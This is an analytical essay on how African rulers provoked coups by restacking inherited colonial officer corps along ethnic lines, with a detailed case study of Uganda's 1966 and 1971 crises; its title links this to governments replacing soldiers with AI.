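# Coups provoked by African rulers who remade their colonial armies along ethnic lines, and what they suggest about replacing soldiers with AI

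## Colonial armies and the problem of loyalty at independence

When the European empires in Africa broke up, mostly between the mid-1950s and the late 1960s, the new states took over soldiers whom the colonial powers had recruited, trained and commanded. Several new rulers distrusted these soldiers and tried to replace the officers with men from their own ethnic group. The political scientist Kristen Harkness argues in *When Soldiers Rebel* that these attempts repeatedly set off coups and mutinies, because officers who saw that they were about to lose their posts moved against the government while they still had troops to command. If that is right, the danger comes after a government decides to replace its armed force and before the replacement can fight, and a government that replaced its soldiers with AI systems might face the same danger.

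### Who served in the colonial armies

Adekson (1979) pointed out in *Ethnicity and Army Recruitment in Colonial Plural Societies* that every sub-Saharan country with an army in the 1970s, except Ethiopia and Liberia, had inherited it from a colonial power. In the British and Belgian territories, Europeans served as officers and Africans in the ranks. Officers, who together make up the officer corps, range from second lieutenant to general and hold a commission from the state that entitles them to command. Non-commissioned officers, the sergeants and corporals, are senior soldiers from the ranks who make sure orders are carried out. Africans could become non-commissioned officers but rise no higher. The South African journalist Ruth First (1970) wrote in *The Barrel of a Gun* that before the Second World War the highest rank a Nigerian could reach was battalion sergeant-major, and that Nigerian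 soldiers of any rank had to stand to attention for a British sergeant.

The colonial armies were small. Between the world wars, Britain had about 19,000 African soldiers across its African empire. Their everyday work was closer to policing than to war, and included putting down tax revolts, strikes and nationalist demonstrations. They had to be willing to fire on the people around them, and this strongly influenced whom the recruiters wanted.

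The official theory came from India. After the uprising of 1857, British officers there developed a doctrine of "martial races", which held that some groups were manlier, more loyal and better suited to soldiering than others. A "race" could be any ethnic or religious group with a warlike reputation. *Martial Races, Theory of*, an entry in the online encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, describes how the officers kept adjusting the doctrine to the political needs of the moment. Officers who had served in India then brought the idea to Africa.

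The theory of martial races described Africans poorly. British officials thought the Kamba of Kenya were the finest martial race on the continent, but Timothy Parsons, in *Wakamba warriors are soldiers of the Queen*, found that the label had little to do with Kamba culture or any earlier military tradition. Instead, a people looked most "martial" when the colonial economy had begun to change its way of life and army pay was still attractive. Fighting ability was evidently not the main qualification. The Ashanti of the Gold Coast (now Ghana) had fought the British repeatedly, most recently in 1900, and British officers admired them for it, but the colonial authorities resisted taking them into the local regiment on political grounds.

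A rule often credited to Frederick Lugard, who raised the West African Frontier Force and later governed Nigeria, holds that groups weak in politics should be strong in the army, and vice versa. Lugard's recommendation in *The Dual Mandate in British Tropical Africa* (1922) was narrower. He wrote that where a handful of Europeans governed a large population, the chief danger was disaffection among their own troops. He attributed mutinies to soldiers' grievances and to officers who had lost touch with their men, not to politics. As a precaution, he wanted battalions of "races which have no affinities with the population" of the district where they served, and rifles locked up under the supervision of British sergeants. The rule credited to him goes further than this separation of soldiers from nearby civilians, although recruitment in practice came fairly close to it.

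In Uganda, the recruiters concentrated on the Acholi, who lived in the north, far from the powerful kingdom of Buganda around the capital. In Kenya, they recruited the Kamba and the Kalenjin and avoided the Kikuyu, whom they regarded as politically aggressive. By 1957 the Kamba were about 11 per cent of Kenya's people and 41 per cent of its African soldiers. The pattern was similar in West Africa, where northerners supplied around 70 per cent of Nigeria's troops by the mid-1960s and, until 1961, 80 per cent of Ghana's non-commissioned officers. According to First, the pattern also reflected poverty, since young men in these districts had few other openings.

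The Belgians also looked for martial races, but in the Congo their standing orders required every platoon to contain men from at least four tribes, to make a conspiracy harder. France drew soldiers from its African colonies for its own wars, introduced conscription in 1912, and ran its African troops from Dakar and Brazzaville without regard to the borders between colonies. A French territory approaching independence could therefore have many veterans but no army of its own. Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso) had some 150,000 men who had served France, one adult male in six, and its national army had only 1,500 men in 1966.

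### Replacing the European officers

Britain and Belgium waited until very late to replace European officers with Africans, a process officials called Africanisation. No more than one officer in ten was Ghanaian when Ghana became independent in 1957. Nigeria had 45 African officers in 1958, about one in seven, and did not replace the last Europeans until 1965, five years after independence. Only the Sudan, which mattered to British strategy in the Middle East, had an entirely Sudanese officer corps at independence, in 1956.

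East Africa was the slowest region to commission African officers. The King's African Rifles, the force that covered Kenya, Uganda and Tanganyika, commissioned its first twelve in July 1961. The plan then was to have 28 by the end of 1963. Two months later the commanding general, seeing how fast the political situation was changing, asked for 70 by the middle of 1962.

The haste largely determined who became an officer. Commanders had no time to train a new generation, so they promoted the men they already had, and the officer corps took on the ethnic pattern of colonial recruitment. In August 1963, four months before independence, Kenya had 81 African officers, of whom 31 were Kamba and 17 Kalenjin. Only seven were Kikuyu and eight Luo, although these were the country's two largest peoples and the main supporters of the party about to govern it. When Kenyan ministers complained, the British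 replied that there was practically nobody else in the ranks to promote.

Haste also produced young senior officers. Ten Kenyans became majors between the ages of 27 and 32, and men commissioned before independence held most of the top commands until the end of the century. Officers promoted that quickly had much to lose, and those just below them could expect the posts above to stay filled for decades.

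### Why the new rulers feared their soldiers

Except in Algeria, and to some extent Morocco, Africa's colonial soldiers had played no part in the struggle for independence, and any who had fought in it had fought for the colonial power. According to the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, a US Department of Defense research institute, Julius Nyerere, the first president of Tanganyika, kept away from his army for this reason and saw it as an instrument of colonial repression. Events around 1960 made such distrust unlikely to fade.

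In November 1958, less than three years after independence, General Ibrahim Abboud took power in the Sudan, and his junta ruled until 1964. The Sudanese army was the only colonial army that had completed Africanisation on time, so having Sudanese officers did not protect the government from a military takeover.

The Congo was worse. At independence, on 30 June 1960, the highest-ranking Congolese in the Force Publique, the colonial army, were three sergeant-majors. Its Belgian commander, General Émile Janssens, gathered several hundred angry non-commissioned officers and wrote "After Independence = Before Independence" on a blackboard. That evening a column of reinforcements from a nearby garrison refused to march and arrested its own officers. The mutiny spread, the European officers disappeared almost overnight, and the state began to collapse. In September Colonel Joseph Mobutu, the chief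 of staff, took the capital with 200 men. Mixing men of four different tribes in each platoon had not helped, because they shared a resentment of the white officers who would not promote them.

Rwanda also showed, along ethnic lines, how quickly a ruling group could lose power once it lost its armed backing. In January 1961, before the country was independent, Hutu politicians backed by Belgian officials declared the Tutsi monarchy abolished.

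When members of Nigeria's parliament pressed for faster promotion of Nigerian officers, the defence minister, Muhammadu Ribadu, answered that experience had to come first, because "we do not want to have another Mobutu". His worry was reasonable, since a tenth of the army could overthrow a president even if the rest was loyal to him. By First's count, 500 soldiers from an army of 10,000 took part in the coup that overthrew Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana in 1966, and 60 paratroopers in the one that unseated the president of Dahomey (now Benin) at the end of 1967. In Khartoum, whoever got guns to the two Nile bridges first controlled the city.

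### What a ruler could do about it

One option was to recruit broadly, so that no ethnic group dominated. Kenneth Kaunda did this in Zambia, where the British had made it easier by already drawing soldiers from across the country, and he kept balancing the groups at every level of government. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies also cites Tanganyika as a colonial army without a dominant group, though First writes that its recruits came mainly from two peoples, the Hehe and the Kuria. Broad recruitment changes the officer corps slowly, because new cadets take many years to reach the ranks that command battalions. It can also breed resentment. *Today they are going to kill us*, a study of the Nigerian army between 1957 and 1966, traces how a regional quota for recruits lowered professional standards and embittered rival groups.

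A ruler could also leave the army mostly alone and build a parallel force outside it, such as a presidential guard, militia or special unit, that was strong enough to balance it. Jomo Kenyatta, Kenya's first president, recruited paramilitary units from his fellow Kikuyu. Presidential guards in Africa usually answer to the head of state rather than the defence ministry, and tend to be better equipped and trained than regular soldiers. They are also close enough to the ruler to turn on him, as Ethiopia's Imperial Guard did when it tried to overthrow the emperor in December 1960.

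Or the ruler could change the army itself through ethnic stacking, which means filling it, or at least its command, with co-ethnics (people of the ruler's own ethnic group) to secure its loyalty. Harkness traces the habit to colonial practice, from which African leaders learned to treat shared ethnicity as a proxy for loyalty. Lugard wanted soldiers with no ties to the people they policed. The new rulers instead wanted soldiers with ties to themselves, but they kept the assumption that a man's origin predicts whom he will obey.

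Whether stacking displaces anyone depends on who already holds the commissions. An officer corps is *matched* if the ruler's own group dominates it, or if it does not yet exist, as in some of the former French colonies. The ruler can then appoint co-ethnics without first removing an established body of officers from other groups. An officer corps is *unmatched* if it is mixed or if another group dominates it. Stacking then requires *restacking*, which means replacing officers of one ethnic make-up with officers of another while those being replaced are still armed and in their posts. Harkness's argument is chiefly about these officers. Whether a group dominates is partly a matter of judgement, but many cases are clear. Kenya's officer corps in 1963 was unmatched, since the prime minister was Kikuyu but only seven of the 81 African officers were.

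### Why officers matter more than the ranks

These definitions consider only officers, even for armies like Nigeria's and Ghana's, where northerners were a large majority of the troops or the sergeants. They do so because officers can move soldiers by order. A major can send a company to surround the radio station at night without the men knowing why until they get there. A private who wanted to do the same would have to persuade the company one man at a time, and any of them could report him.

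The record of who leads coups fits this. *Do Coup Leaders Matter?* (Jong-A-Pin and Yu, 2010) covers the leaders of some 452 coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2007. A coup attempt is an illegal, open attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to remove the head of government, and about half of these succeeded. In 358 cases the leader was a soldier of known rank. Officers ranked brigadier-general or higher led 166 of these attempts, majors and colonels led 140, captains and lieutenants led 44, and sergeants led eight. Commissioned officers thus led 98 per cent of them. (Civilians led another 30 attempts and members of royal families ten; the leaders of the other 53 are unknown.) Attempts by higher-ranking officers also succeeded more often.

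The figures cover the whole world, not just Africa, and they probably overstate how many coups generals led. Jong-A-Pin and Yu identified leaders from newspapers and reference works, which tend to name whoever ends up speaking for the coup. In Nigeria in January 1966, for example, young officers started the coup, but a general finished in charge. Correcting for this would mostly move cases from one rank of officer to another, however, and would add few to the number led by sergeants.

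Ordinary soldiers did rebel, but usually over pay and promotion, and usually without trying to govern. In January 1964 soldiers in Tanganyika, Uganda and Kenya mutinied within days of one another. British troops put down the mutinies, and all three governments survived. Sierra Leone was an exception. In April 1968 privates and non-commissioned officers there overthrew a military government and locked up nearly every officer in the country. Ruth First, who arrived in Freetown that night, watched soldiers search the neighbourhood for officers. The army had only one battalion, with fewer than fifty officers to arrest.

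## Why officers who expect to be replaced may strike first

Remaking an army along ethnic lines threatens the careers of the people best placed to overthrow the government. That gives them a motive, but most armies contain officers with grievances, and few of those officers ever move against a ruler. Harkness's theory is largely about why officers who have put up with a great deal for years might suddenly act.

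### From favouritism to a coup

The sequence starts when a ruler who distrusts the army begins to favour members of his own ethnic group. He might promote them ahead of more senior men, reserve places for them at the military academy, or recruit a new guard unit from his home district. These steps may do little immediate harm to a serving officer from another group, but they let him see that the ruler's trust depends on ethnicity, which an officer cannot change by passing exams or obeying orders. He can see a purge coming, in which the ruler dismisses, arrests or kills officers whose loyalty he doubts.

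An officer who was replaced would lose more than his salary. In states that run on patronage, officials give jobs, contracts and favours to their followers, so an officer's relatives and home district may depend on him too. Harkness argues that exclusion is especially damaging where patronage follows ethnic lines.

Meanwhile, his ability to resist is shrinking. Each time the ruler puts a co-ethnic in charge of a battalion or an armoury, the other officers have less to fight with, and once they are out of the army they have a grievance but no troops. Harkness therefore expects the greatest danger from people who still belong to an institution but can see that they are about to lose their place in it. They have a stronger motive than officers who feel secure and are far more able to act than people who have been outside for years, so they act while they still command soldiers.

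The danger continues after a successful coup, because the fallen ruler's co-ethnics are still in the army and can expect the new rulers to purge them next. If the new rulers do so, or seem likely to, these officers have a reason to strike first. The result can be a coup trap, a run of coups and counter-coups in which each one makes the next more likely. A failed coup can have a similar effect, since it gives the ruler a reason to hurry the purge that the plotters feared.

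Most explanations of ethnic rebellion start from inequality between groups or from a group's exclusion from power. Harkness objects that these conditions can last for decades, while rebellion is rare. When each ethnic group is counted once per year, a violent conflict began in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. Attempts to build or dismantle an ethnic army are also rare, and fairly brief, so they may better explain why violence breaks out when it does. In research on civil wars, Lars-Erik Cederman and colleagues similarly found that groups that had recently lost power were the most likely to rebel. They attribute this to the emotional shock of demotion, while Harkness gives more weight to the loss of privilege and patronage. Their finding supports a theory about coups only indirectly, because a group that starts a civil war has usually already lost its hold on the army.

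Ethnicity may also make it easier to find fellow plotters. Sudduth (2016) points out in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* that a coup succeeds only if enough other officers support it, and that officers under a dictator hide their opinions because he can punish them for speaking. A would-be plotter therefore cannot easily tell who would join him. An ethnic purge helps him guess, because it gives a whole group of officers the same reason to be afraid, and they know who belongs to the group.

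Officers who seize power have a strong incentive to say they acted in self-defence, so their accounts are weak evidence that they feared being replaced. The evidence is stronger if the ruler had visibly begun to change the officer corps before the plot formed, and if the plotters came from the groups that stood to lose.

### Which armies are at risk

Harkness's argument about independence applies where the officers are not from the ruler's ethnic group. There, filling the corps with the ruler's own group threatens men who already command troops. Where the officers already share the ruler's ethnicity, other groups may resent the favouritism, but the young men the academy turns away have no troops to lead in a coup.

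An unmatched corps is not enough to provoke a coup. The ruler must also try to restack it, or at least convince the officers that he will. This claim is therefore narrower than the idea that ethnically diverse countries have more coups. Harkness (2016) notes in *The Ethnic Army and the State* that early cross-national studies found little consistent evidence linking ethnicity to coups. One reason, according to Lindemann (2011) in *The Ethnic Politics of Coup Avoidance*, is that researchers had no figures on the ethnic make-up of armies and used that of whole countries instead. This would have been badly misleading in Kenya, where the Kikuyu were numerous in the population but scarce among the officers.

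Lindemann also classifies governments and armies more finely, as "biased" if one ethnic group holds the key posts, "polarised" if two rival groups share them, and "balanced" if no group is clearly favoured. He expects few coups when both are balanced, or when both are biased towards the same group. But he expects many when both are polarised between the same two groups, even though they match. Politicians on each side then look for allies among their own group's officers. The side with less power may launch a coup to gain more, and the other side may launch a preventive coup to stop it.

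Lindemann rates a balanced army under a biased government as only a medium risk, because officers from different groups watch one another. Harkness considers a mixed officer corps dangerous when the ruler is determined to stack it with his own ethnic group. The two assessments differ because Lindemann grades an army's composition at a given moment, while Harkness looks at a ruler's attempt to change it. A balanced army could therefore be fairly safe for ten years and become dangerous within months of a new promotions policy.

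### Why the ruler cannot simply promise to stop

A coup is bad for the ruler and a serious gamble for the officers, so both might prefer a deal in which they all keep their posts. But the ruler cannot bind himself to it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which one side would gain by making a promise that the other believed, but everyone can see that it will have good reason to break the promise later. By next year the ruler may have enough loyal units to purge the old officers at little risk, and no court would stop him. Even if he is sincere today, the officers cannot rely on his promise as proof, because an insincere ruler would make the same one.

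The officers, for their part, cannot prove that they will never attempt a coup. *The Enemy Within* (Roessler 2011) traces ethnic exclusion in Africa to mutual fear among factions that share control of a state's armed forces, since none can be sure that the others will not use their soldiers to take all the power. A ruler who puts trusted men in key commands may only want protection, but the other factions see him getting stronger at their expense. In a review of Roessler's later book on the subject, the political scientist Cullen Hendrix describes how this gives them an incentive to strike first.

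The same thing can happen without ethnic divisions. *Coup-Proofing and Civil War* (Sudduth 2016) reviews work by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues on armies that governments enlarge to fight rebels. The soldiers expect the government to shrink the army after the war, and since it cannot credibly promise otherwise, they may seize power first. A government can avoid this by building an army so large that no government would dare cut it. A mid-sized army is riskier because it is strong enough to carry out a coup, but its soldiers still fear cuts. The review also covers Milan Svolik's argument that officers often have poor information about what a government intends, so they may wrongly conclude that it is breaking its word.

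Ethnic stacking also gives officers a simple way to predict who will be removed. An officer who hears that the army will shrink by a third can hope to stay, but one who hears that only members of the ruler's own ethnic group are trusted already knows whether he belongs to it.

### A worked example

An example with made-up numbers shows how fear of a purge and the odds of success together affect an officer's decision to attempt a coup. Suppose that keeping his post is worth 10 to him and losing it in a purge is worth 0. A successful coup is worth 12, and a failed one is worth −10 because its leaders may face prison or a firing squad.

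If a coup has a 60 per cent chance of success, its expected value is 0.6 × 12 − 0.4 × 10, or 3.2. The value of staying loyal depends on how likely the officer thinks a purge is. If he puts it at 50 per cent, staying loyal is worth 5, so he does nothing. At 68 per cent, staying loyal is worth 3.2, the same as the coup, and if he thinks a purge is any likelier than that, he strikes.

| Chance that a coup succeeds | Expected value of a coup | Officers strike if they think the chance of a purge is above |
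|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.6 | 24% |
| 60% | 3.2 | 68% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 90% |
| 20% | −5.6 | They never strike |

A coup with a 20 per cent chance of success is worth −5.6 to an officer. Being purged is worth 0, so he does not attempt a coup even if he is certain to be purged. With these values, the same is true whenever the chance of success is below about 45 per cent.

Ambition alone gives an officer little reason to attempt a coup here. An officer who feels completely safe would gain only 2 points from a successful coup, and he would need to be more than 91 per cent sure of winning before he tried. An officer who fears losing what he already has would accept lower odds.

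The table also assumes that the officers must act now or never. Suppose they think a purge is 70 per cent likely, but their chance of success will still be 60 per cent next year. They should wait, because if the purge never comes they keep posts worth 10, and if it does come they can launch the coup then, for 3.2. Waiting is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 3.2, or 5.24, which is better than striking today. But if a new presidential guard will cut their chance of success to 20 per cent by next year, a coup will then be hopeless. Waiting is worth only 3, and they do slightly better by striking now. The threat of a purge is the same in both cases, but the officers strike early only when their power is about to shrink.

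A ruler could offer officers a generous pension instead of verbal assurances. If the pension made dismissal worth 5 instead of 0, staying loyal would always be worth at least 5, which is more than the 3.2 a coup is worth. But the officers would have to believe that the payments would continue after they gave up their troops, which is the same commitment problem.

The example treats the officers as one person. Real officers disagree about the odds and have different amounts to lose, and some join coups out of conviction or loyalty to a friend. A ruler who has reassured nine of his ten battalion commanders may still face a coup attempt by the tenth.

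### The ruler's dilemma over speed and secrecy

A ruler is in danger during the transition period, which runs from when officers learn that they will be replaced until the new force can defeat them. Training loyal officers takes years, so if he openly favours co-ethnics from the start, the existing officers have years of warning.

He could instead dismiss all the officers he fears at once, but a dismissed commander does not immediately lose his influence. In October 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, sacked the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was out of the country. The army refused to obey the replacement and, according to Sudduth, within 17 hours had taken the main state buildings and arrested both Sharif and the new chief. In Guinea-Bissau in 1998, President João Bernardo Vieira dismissed his chief of staff, Ansumane Mané, and Mané's supporters promptly rebelled.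 Neither dismissal was part of an ethnic restacking, but both show that dismissing a commander achieves little if the soldiers prefer him to his replacement. Sacking many officers at once also risks giving them all a reason to act together.

Rulers may struggle to prevent a coup by keeping a purge secret. Svolik has argued that rulers can gain power at their allies' expense when nobody notices, but Sudduth replies that purges are usually visible to insiders and that some rulers want them to be. Saddam Hussein, for example, announced the names of officers suspected of disloyalty and had them executed in front of their colleagues. Remaking an army along ethnic lines would be particularly hard to hide, since officers read promotion lists and can see who is moving into the new barracks.

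Partial secrecy may be worse for a ruler than none. Once officers suspect a hidden plan, they cannot tell whether the ruler is concealing a purge or not planning one. In the worked example, a rumour, true or false, would set off a coup if it raised their estimate of the chance of a purge from 50 to 70 per cent.

Sudduth argues that rulers purge when their officers are temporarily weak. In a formal model, the officers compare their chance of a successful coup today, *p*₁, with the chance they would have later. Without a purge, that later chance would be *p*₂. A purge of severity *c* reduces it to *p*₂/(1 + *c*). The officers tolerate the purge as long as this is no lower than *p*₁, so the most severe purge they will tolerate is *c* = *p*₂/*p*₁ − 1. If their chance is 30 per cent today and would normally recover to 60 per cent, they will tolerate a purge that halves their later chance. If they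 have no prospect of recovery, any purge would leave them weaker than they are now, so they do better to strike at once.

This creates a puzzle for Harkness's theory, since a ruler who understood the model would purge only as far as the officers would tolerate, and so would never provoke a coup. In the model, however, both sides know the odds, which rulers at independence were poorly placed to judge. Many had never commanded soldiers, and some of their senior officers had held commissions for only a year or two. Coups set off by restacking would then result partly from miscalculation by rulers who thought the army weaker or more patient than it was.

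If rulers who face the strongest officers usually leave them alone, as in the model, then the armies that were restacked were disproportionately those where it looked safe. The share of these restackings that led to coups would therefore understate the risk of restacking an army chosen at random.

### What happens after the first coup

In *Ethnic Groups in Conflict*, Horowitz (1985) distinguishes two patterns of repeated ethnic coup. In the "see-saw" pattern, rival groups overthrow each other in turn. In the "attritional" pattern, the winners turn on one another, and each coup leaves a narrower group in control.

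A see-saw of coups can continue only while the losers still command enough troops to try again. Fear of this gives the winners a strong reason to purge their rivals thoroughly. A thorough purge may stop the see-saw and start the attrition, because the groups that remain no longer have a common enemy and begin to worry about each other. Syria largely followed this pattern after the Baath party's coup in 1963. Officers from the Alawite, Druze and Ismaili minorities gained ground at the expense of Sunnis. Druze officers lost out in turn after a failed coup in 1966, and Alawites came to dominate the army. Even then, one Alawite overthrew another when Hafez al-Assad took power from Salah Jadid in 1970.

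Shared ethnicity evidently does not guarantee loyalty. Once everyone in the high command comes from the same group, a ruler has to use something else to decide whom to trust, such as clan, family or home village, and officers without those ties have reason to fear being replaced.

### Trading coups for civil wars

Roessler argues that rulers who remove ethnic rivals from government make coups less likely but increase the risk of civil war. An expelled faction can no longer seize power from within, so it goes home and organises a rebellion. Rulers often accept this trade-off because a rebellion in a distant province leaves them more time to respond than a coup in the capital.

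Rulers often expel the allies who helped them take power. Roessler used data on the ethnicity of those behind coups and rebellions in Africa and found that former co-conspirators and their co-ethnics were sixteen times more likely to rebel in the first three years after a purge than while they still shared power at the top. Some of that gap probably exists because rulers are most likely to expel allies who were already restless.

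Sudduth's review describes how exclusion helps a rebellion. Former insiders know how the government works, have the experience to organise a movement, and can trade their knowledge to neighbouring states for money and weapons. Ordinary members of the excluded group may join them for protection against indiscriminate reprisals. The government also loses the local leaders who kept the peace in the group's home region and reported who was arming.

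Measures against coups can also weaken the army that has to fight rebels. Powell (2014), in *Trading coups for civil war*, argues that African leaders built up their defences against coups and neglected the regular forces they would need against an insurgency. Rival units that never train together coordinate badly in the field, and officers promoted for loyalty may not be good at their jobs. But Jessica Maves Braithwaite and Sudduth found that in autocracies that had already had a civil war, purges of officers made another civil war less likely, perhaps because they showed that the ruler was strong enough to carry them out.

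Harkness does not dispute that exclusion can lead to civil war, but she argues that it can raise the risk of a coup at the same time, because groups losing their position will fight with whatever they have. Officers who still command troops attempt a coup, and those who have lost their troops may turn to insurgency.

The two arguments are easier to reconcile if we separate the process of excluding a group from its aftermath. Roessler's exchange of risks describes a group that is already out of power and so has few soldiers to command. Harkness mainly describes the months or years in which the ruler is still pushing the group out. Roessler's data also record which groups have a share in central government, and a group can lose its ministers well before it loses its colonels.

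## Uganda: the coups of 1966, 1971 and 1985

Between 1966 and 1985, soldiers decided four times who would govern Uganda. Harkness opens *When Soldiers Rebel* with the country, and we know more about the ethnic make-up of its army than about that of most other African armies. But the most often repeated evidence, a secret plan to disarm most of the army's ethnic groups, comes from Idi Amin, who revealed it the day after he overthrew the government.

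### Obote takes full power

The British concentrated economic development in the south of Uganda, home to the kingdom of Buganda and its people, the Baganda, and recruited most of their soldiers in the north. Milton Obote, the prime minister at independence in 1962, was also a northerner, a Langi from the district of Lango. Northerners were about a fifth of the population in 1966 but held 53 per cent of the posts in the army command, according to figures Lindemann compiled from Amii Omara-Otunnu's history of the Ugandan military. But the north contains many peoples. The Acholi held 15 per cent of the posts, the Langi 13.5 per cent, and the Lugbara, from the West Nile region in the far north-west, 9 per cent. Obote's officer corps was therefore unmatched, even though about half of it came from the north.

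Obote at first governed in alliance with the Buganda monarchists, whose king, the Kabaka, became Uganda's ceremonial president. The alliance broke up in mid-1964, and both sides looked for support in the army. Its commander, Shaban Opolot, had family ties to the Kabaka, so Obote turned to northern officers, above all Opolot's deputy, Idi Amin. Amin belonged to the Kakwa, one of the smaller West Nile peoples, and had risen from captain to deputy commander in three years. In mid-1965 Obote took direct control of the defence ministry. According to Lindemann, the Kabaka and Opolot responded by recruiting a secret army and posting units loyal to Obote far from the capital.

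In February 1966 Obote's opponents in parliament opened an inquiry into whether he, Amin and others had taken gold and ivory from Congolese rebels, and demanded Amin's suspension. The Ugandan newspaper Daily Monitor recounts that Amin threatened to reveal everything if the government suspended him, and that Obote and his defence minister promised him command of the army in return for his support. On 17 February Obote flew to Nairobi and asked whether the British troops stationed there could intervene in Uganda. Five days later he had the leaders of the opposing faction arrested and took all the powers of government. In May Amin led the army's attack on the Kabaka's palace, and the king fled to London, where he died in 1969.

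Lindemann counts this as Uganda's first coup, but Obote was already head of government, so it was a self-coup, in which a leader illegally expands his own power. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) excludes self-coups from its definition of a coup attempt. The case matters here mainly for what Obote did to the army afterwards. According to Harkness, he purged it of Baganda soldiers and replaced them with northerners. The Baganda had strong reason to resist, but no coup followed. They held only 9 per cent of the command posts in the 1966 figures, and their most powerful ally, Opolot, was in prison by October.

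### Two recruiters in one army

With the Baganda gone, the northerners began to compete with one another. Obote built up two parallel forces to balance the regular army. He recruited the General Service Unit, which also supplied his bodyguards, from his home area of Akokoro, and filled the Special Forces with Langi. Amin, meanwhile, recruited mostly in West Nile. By 1969 Lugbara, Madi and Alur, three of the West Nile peoples, held 42 per cent of the posts in the military police command, and the Langi held 8 per cent. (The figures do not list Amin's own Kakwa separately.)

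Obote survived assassination attempts in 1969 and 1970 and grew suspicious of Amin. His son later told Lindemann that Obote also planned to build a new army from members of his party, following Nyerere's example in Tanzania, and Lindemann thinks this helped turn Amin's faction against Obote. In October 1970 Obote took command of the armed forces. This reduced Amin from commander of all the forces to commander of the army alone, and Brigadier Suleiman Hussein became the army's chief of staff. Amin's closest associates also lost their positions. Harkness writes that Obote had by then decided to narrow the officer corps to the Langi and their Acholi allies.

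The visible part of this record is good evidence for Harkness's theory. Obote had created rival units and demoted the West Nile officers before the coup of January 1971, so those officers did not need to invent a threat afterwards. But he had also let Amin recruit for years. By the time Obote acted, the officers he wanted to weaken controlled much of the military police and had many supporters in the army's best-equipped regiment.

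### January 1971

Amin's troops seized Kampala and the airport at Entebbe early on 25 January 1971, while Obote was on his way home from a Commonwealth conference in Singapore. Keesing's Record of World Events' *President Obote overthrown by Military Coup* (1971), a digest of British and French newspaper reports, summarises the explanation Amin gave the next day. Amin claimed that the interior minister, Basil Bataringaya, had held a secret meeting with Hussein, the heads of the police, prisons and criminal investigation department, and three senior army officers. They had decided that the Acholi and Langi troops, about 75 per cent of the army, would take it over and disarm everyone else. According to Amin, a private soldier revealed the plan on 24 January, and he acted at once to stop it.

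If Amin's claim is true, this would be almost a textbook case of restacking, which is a reason to treat the claim carefully. Harkness attributes it to him, citing Keesing's. Two of the men Amin placed at the meeting, the police and prisons chiefs, supported the coup and joined his cabinet within days. They might have been his informants, but they were hardly independent witnesses. On 8 February that cabinet decided not to publish its planned dossier on the causes of the coup. The soldiers had issued a list of eighteen reasons for overthrowing Obote. Four concern his favouritism towards Lango or his attempts to turn the General Service Unit's parent office into a second army, but none of the eighteen mentions a plan to disarm anyone.

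Obote gave a different account on 30 January. He said he had learned in Singapore of a plot to shoot him as he stepped off his plane, and had ordered the arrest of everyone seen at the plotters' meeting except Amin, who was to be talked out of it. This account is self-serving too, since it makes Amin the aggressor. But it shows that Obote had ordered arrests inside his own army before the army overthrew him.

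The Daily Monitor's *How the 1971 overthrow of president Obote was hatched* gives the most detailed account of how the coup began, drawn from what some of the West Nile soldiers at Malire barracks in Kampala told a reporter more than forty years later. At about seven in the evening on 24 January, the regiment's Acholi commander, Lieutenant-Colonel Augustino Akwangu, had the keys to 24 armoured vehicles locked away and the sentries' guns taken. He called the officers to a meeting and locked them in. A corporal who went to buy beer found Akwangu addressing a room of Acholi and Langi soldiers, was refused entry, and ran to warn the others. Another corporal, Moses Galla, started an armoured car with a tin opener and drove it through the armoury door. The West Nile soldiers armed themselves, captured the men Akwangu had been briefing, and beat Akwangu so badly that he died. Before he died, he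 told them under torture that Obote had ordered him to arrest Amin.

The soldiers then sent a tank to protect Amin, who at first thought it was there to arrest him. By their account, he did not want to be president. They told him they would kill him if he refused, because only a president could save them from prison.

Men who took part in a coup have obvious reasons to call it an accident. Some details also look inflated, such as the roughly 200 officers they remembered being locked in the mess, a high number for one regiment in an army of 5,700. Still, their recollections agree with Obote on the central point, that the government was trying to arrest people that night. They also describe a smaller plan than Amin did, in which Akwangu was isolating the West Nile soldiers who might rescue Amin. Akwangu's adjutant was from West Nile, and the lieutenant who collected the vehicle keys was from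 Karamoja, in the north-east, so the government's side was not only Acholi and Langi.

The coup's supporters also emphasised a "Lango development master plan", dated 1967, in which Obote's supporters in Lango urged him to promote named Langi officers because they did not trust other tribes. It includes a warning that Amin might unite with the Lugbara and overthrow the government. According to the Daily Monitor, the plan's details came from Bataringaya, whom the soldiers had captured and tortured. Given this reported origin and how well the document suited the new rulers, it is weak evidence. Even if it is genuine, it shows what some of Obote's supporters wanted, not what he had decided.

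Amin had personal reasons to fear arrest as well. The auditor-general had found large unauthorised spending by the army, and Obote said a coming trial would show that Amin had arranged the murder of Brigadier Pierino Okoya a year earlier. Amin denied it. Michael Lofchie argued in 1972 that the army acted as a privileged class whose benefits were threatened by Obote's socialist programme. Lindemann replies that Obote had hardly begun implementing it and that the army lived well until the coup.

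Obote was probably trying to arrest Amin or his allies and to disarm the soldiers who might defend them. No good source apart from Amin supports the claim of a wider decision to purge everyone except the Acholi and Langi. Harkness's argument requires only that West Nile soldiers believed they were about to be removed, and after years of rival recruiting they were ready to believe it when someone locked up their weapons. The soldiers' account is harder to reconcile with the idea that officers lead coups, because corporals and a warrant officer did most of the fighting at Malire while their officers were locked in or hiding. Lists of coup leaders name Amin, the general who took over afterwards.

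The 75 per cent figure refers to all ranks, while in 1966 the Acholi and Langi together held only 29 per cent of the command posts. If the figure is roughly right, Amin's side won against a large majority of the army. Control of one armoured regiment in the capital evidently mattered more than numbers. Troops loyal to Obote fought at Jinja, 50 miles away, and perhaps a thousand held out in Karamoja until 29 or 30 January, but Amin had already proclaimed himself head of state on 26 January.

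### Amin rebuilds the army

In the months and years after the coup, Amin had Acholi and Langi soldiers massacred. He filled the army with Kakwa, with Nubians (a Muslim community descended largely from Sudanese soldiers) and with former rebels from southern Sudan. By 1977 these three groups held 60 per cent of the 22 top army posts. Muslims, who made up 5 per cent of the population, held 80 per cent of those posts.

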